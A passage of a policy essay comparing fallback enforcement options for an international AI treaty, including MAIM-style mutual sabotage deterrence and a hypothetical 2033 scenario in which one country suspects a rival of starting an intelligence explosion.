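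Some strategists think that states would sabotage each other's AI projects even without a treaty. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* describes a framework proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, if one state tried to gain control through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly spoil a training run or, in the extreme case, bomb a data centre. Unlike in Plan A's arrangement, the state that acts would not have to lose its own compute, although the target could retaliate in kind.

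*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* presents the argument that states will sabotage rivals anyway, and that this could be stabilising. If no country can build superintelligence alone, AI development has to proceed on terms that the others at least tacitly accept. On this view, governments should get better at sabotage, prepare plans for an attack and tell each other how they would respond to particular actions.

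The main difficulty is knowing when to act. The blog post on Plan A's missing dispute procedure points out that radar stations can detect nuclear missiles after launch, and that each side knows the other can see them. An intelligence explosion has no such signal. A government would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to judge research that might be harmless.

This uncertainty could also encourage early attacks. *To MAIM or not to MAIM* argues that the AI race increases the incentive to strike a competitor's infrastructure first, and calls MAIM unrealistic. It proposes making AI systems harder to attack instead. That would reduce the temptation to strike early but also weaken deterrence by sabotage, which works only if each side's projects remain vulnerable. Plan A instead deliberately keeps the data centres exposed.

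### The three fallbacks compared

The speeds in the table are rough estimates and assume that the governments have prepared in advance.

| | Everyone may race | Both sides lose compute | The others act against the violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must act** | Each government, by lifting its own limits | The rival, by withholding messages or seizing data centres | Any state or group with the means to do it |
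| **Speed** | Days to start, perhaps months to catch up | Minutes or hours with locks, days with troops | Hours or days for sabotage once A has a plan, months for sanctions |
| **Cost** | A race with all the chips built since signing | Most AI services on both sides, and perhaps much of industry | Retaliation by the violator, possibly war |
| **Why the violator might believe it** | A can restart cheaply and hopes to avoid losing | A fears a breakout more than economic collapse | The violator is too weak to retaliate, or A thinks its own survival is at stake |

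A race is the easiest threat to carry out, but it does the least to prevent the disaster the agreement was meant to avert. Destroying compute would do more if governments followed through, but the threat becomes less credible as their economies come to depend on AI. Acting only against the violator is less risky if the violator is weak, but the states most able to build superintelligence are also the most dangerous to attack.

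### One disputed alarm

Suppose it is 2033 and countries A and B have built large data centres under a deal like Plan A. For two days, the public records of one of B's data centres have shown an unusually large experiment. B says it is alignment research. Several experts in A think it is a disguised attempt to start an intelligence explosion, and A's government puts the chance of this at one in three. On Davidson's figures, an explosion would take about two weeks, so a seventh of that time may already have passed.

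If the fallback is a race, country A tells its companies to start research beyond the agreement's limits. If country B did break the agreement, A is only a few days behind, but two countries are now doing the most dangerous kind of AI research at once. If B didn't, it sees A's companies break the limits and may conclude that the alarm was an excuse. A can still stop its companies in the first few days, but after that they may have systems that neither government would want the other to keep.

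With mutual destruction, A's decision depends on how much it stands to lose that year. Using the earlier numbers, the expected benefit of acting is 1/3 × 0.8 × 10, or about 2.7, so A would act if it stood to lose 1 but hold back if it stood to lose 5. If A acted and B was innocent, B would probably cut off A's chips within hours, and both countries would lose most of their AI services because of a mistake.

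How much of this they could repair depends on how the chips were disabled. If the locks only pause the chips, both sides can start sending the messages again once they have resolved the error. If troops have entered the data centres and the staff have wrecked the chips, replacing them could take years. A should therefore use the locks first, and only on the data centre in question. The deal would have to allow this explicitly, because otherwise B might treat a pause at one site as the start of a general attack and shut down everything A had.

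If A acted alone against B, sanctions would take too long. A cyberattack might delay the experiment by a few days and would do little damage if B were innocent. But if B traced the attack, it could reasonably suspect that A was trying to slow down a competitor. B might also have a copy of the experiment elsewhere. Bombing the data centre would be more certain to stop the work there, but it could also kill people and start a war, particularly if the data centre was in B's own territory and B's generals could not tell whether more missiles were coming.

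In each case, A would have a better option if B had already agreed to stop a disputed experiment for 24 hours while outside experts examined it. If B were innocent, it would lose one day. If B refused, A could pause the chips at that site until the inspection was finished. A still would not know at first whether the alarm was correct, but it would not have to decide on the first day whether to risk its economy or a war.
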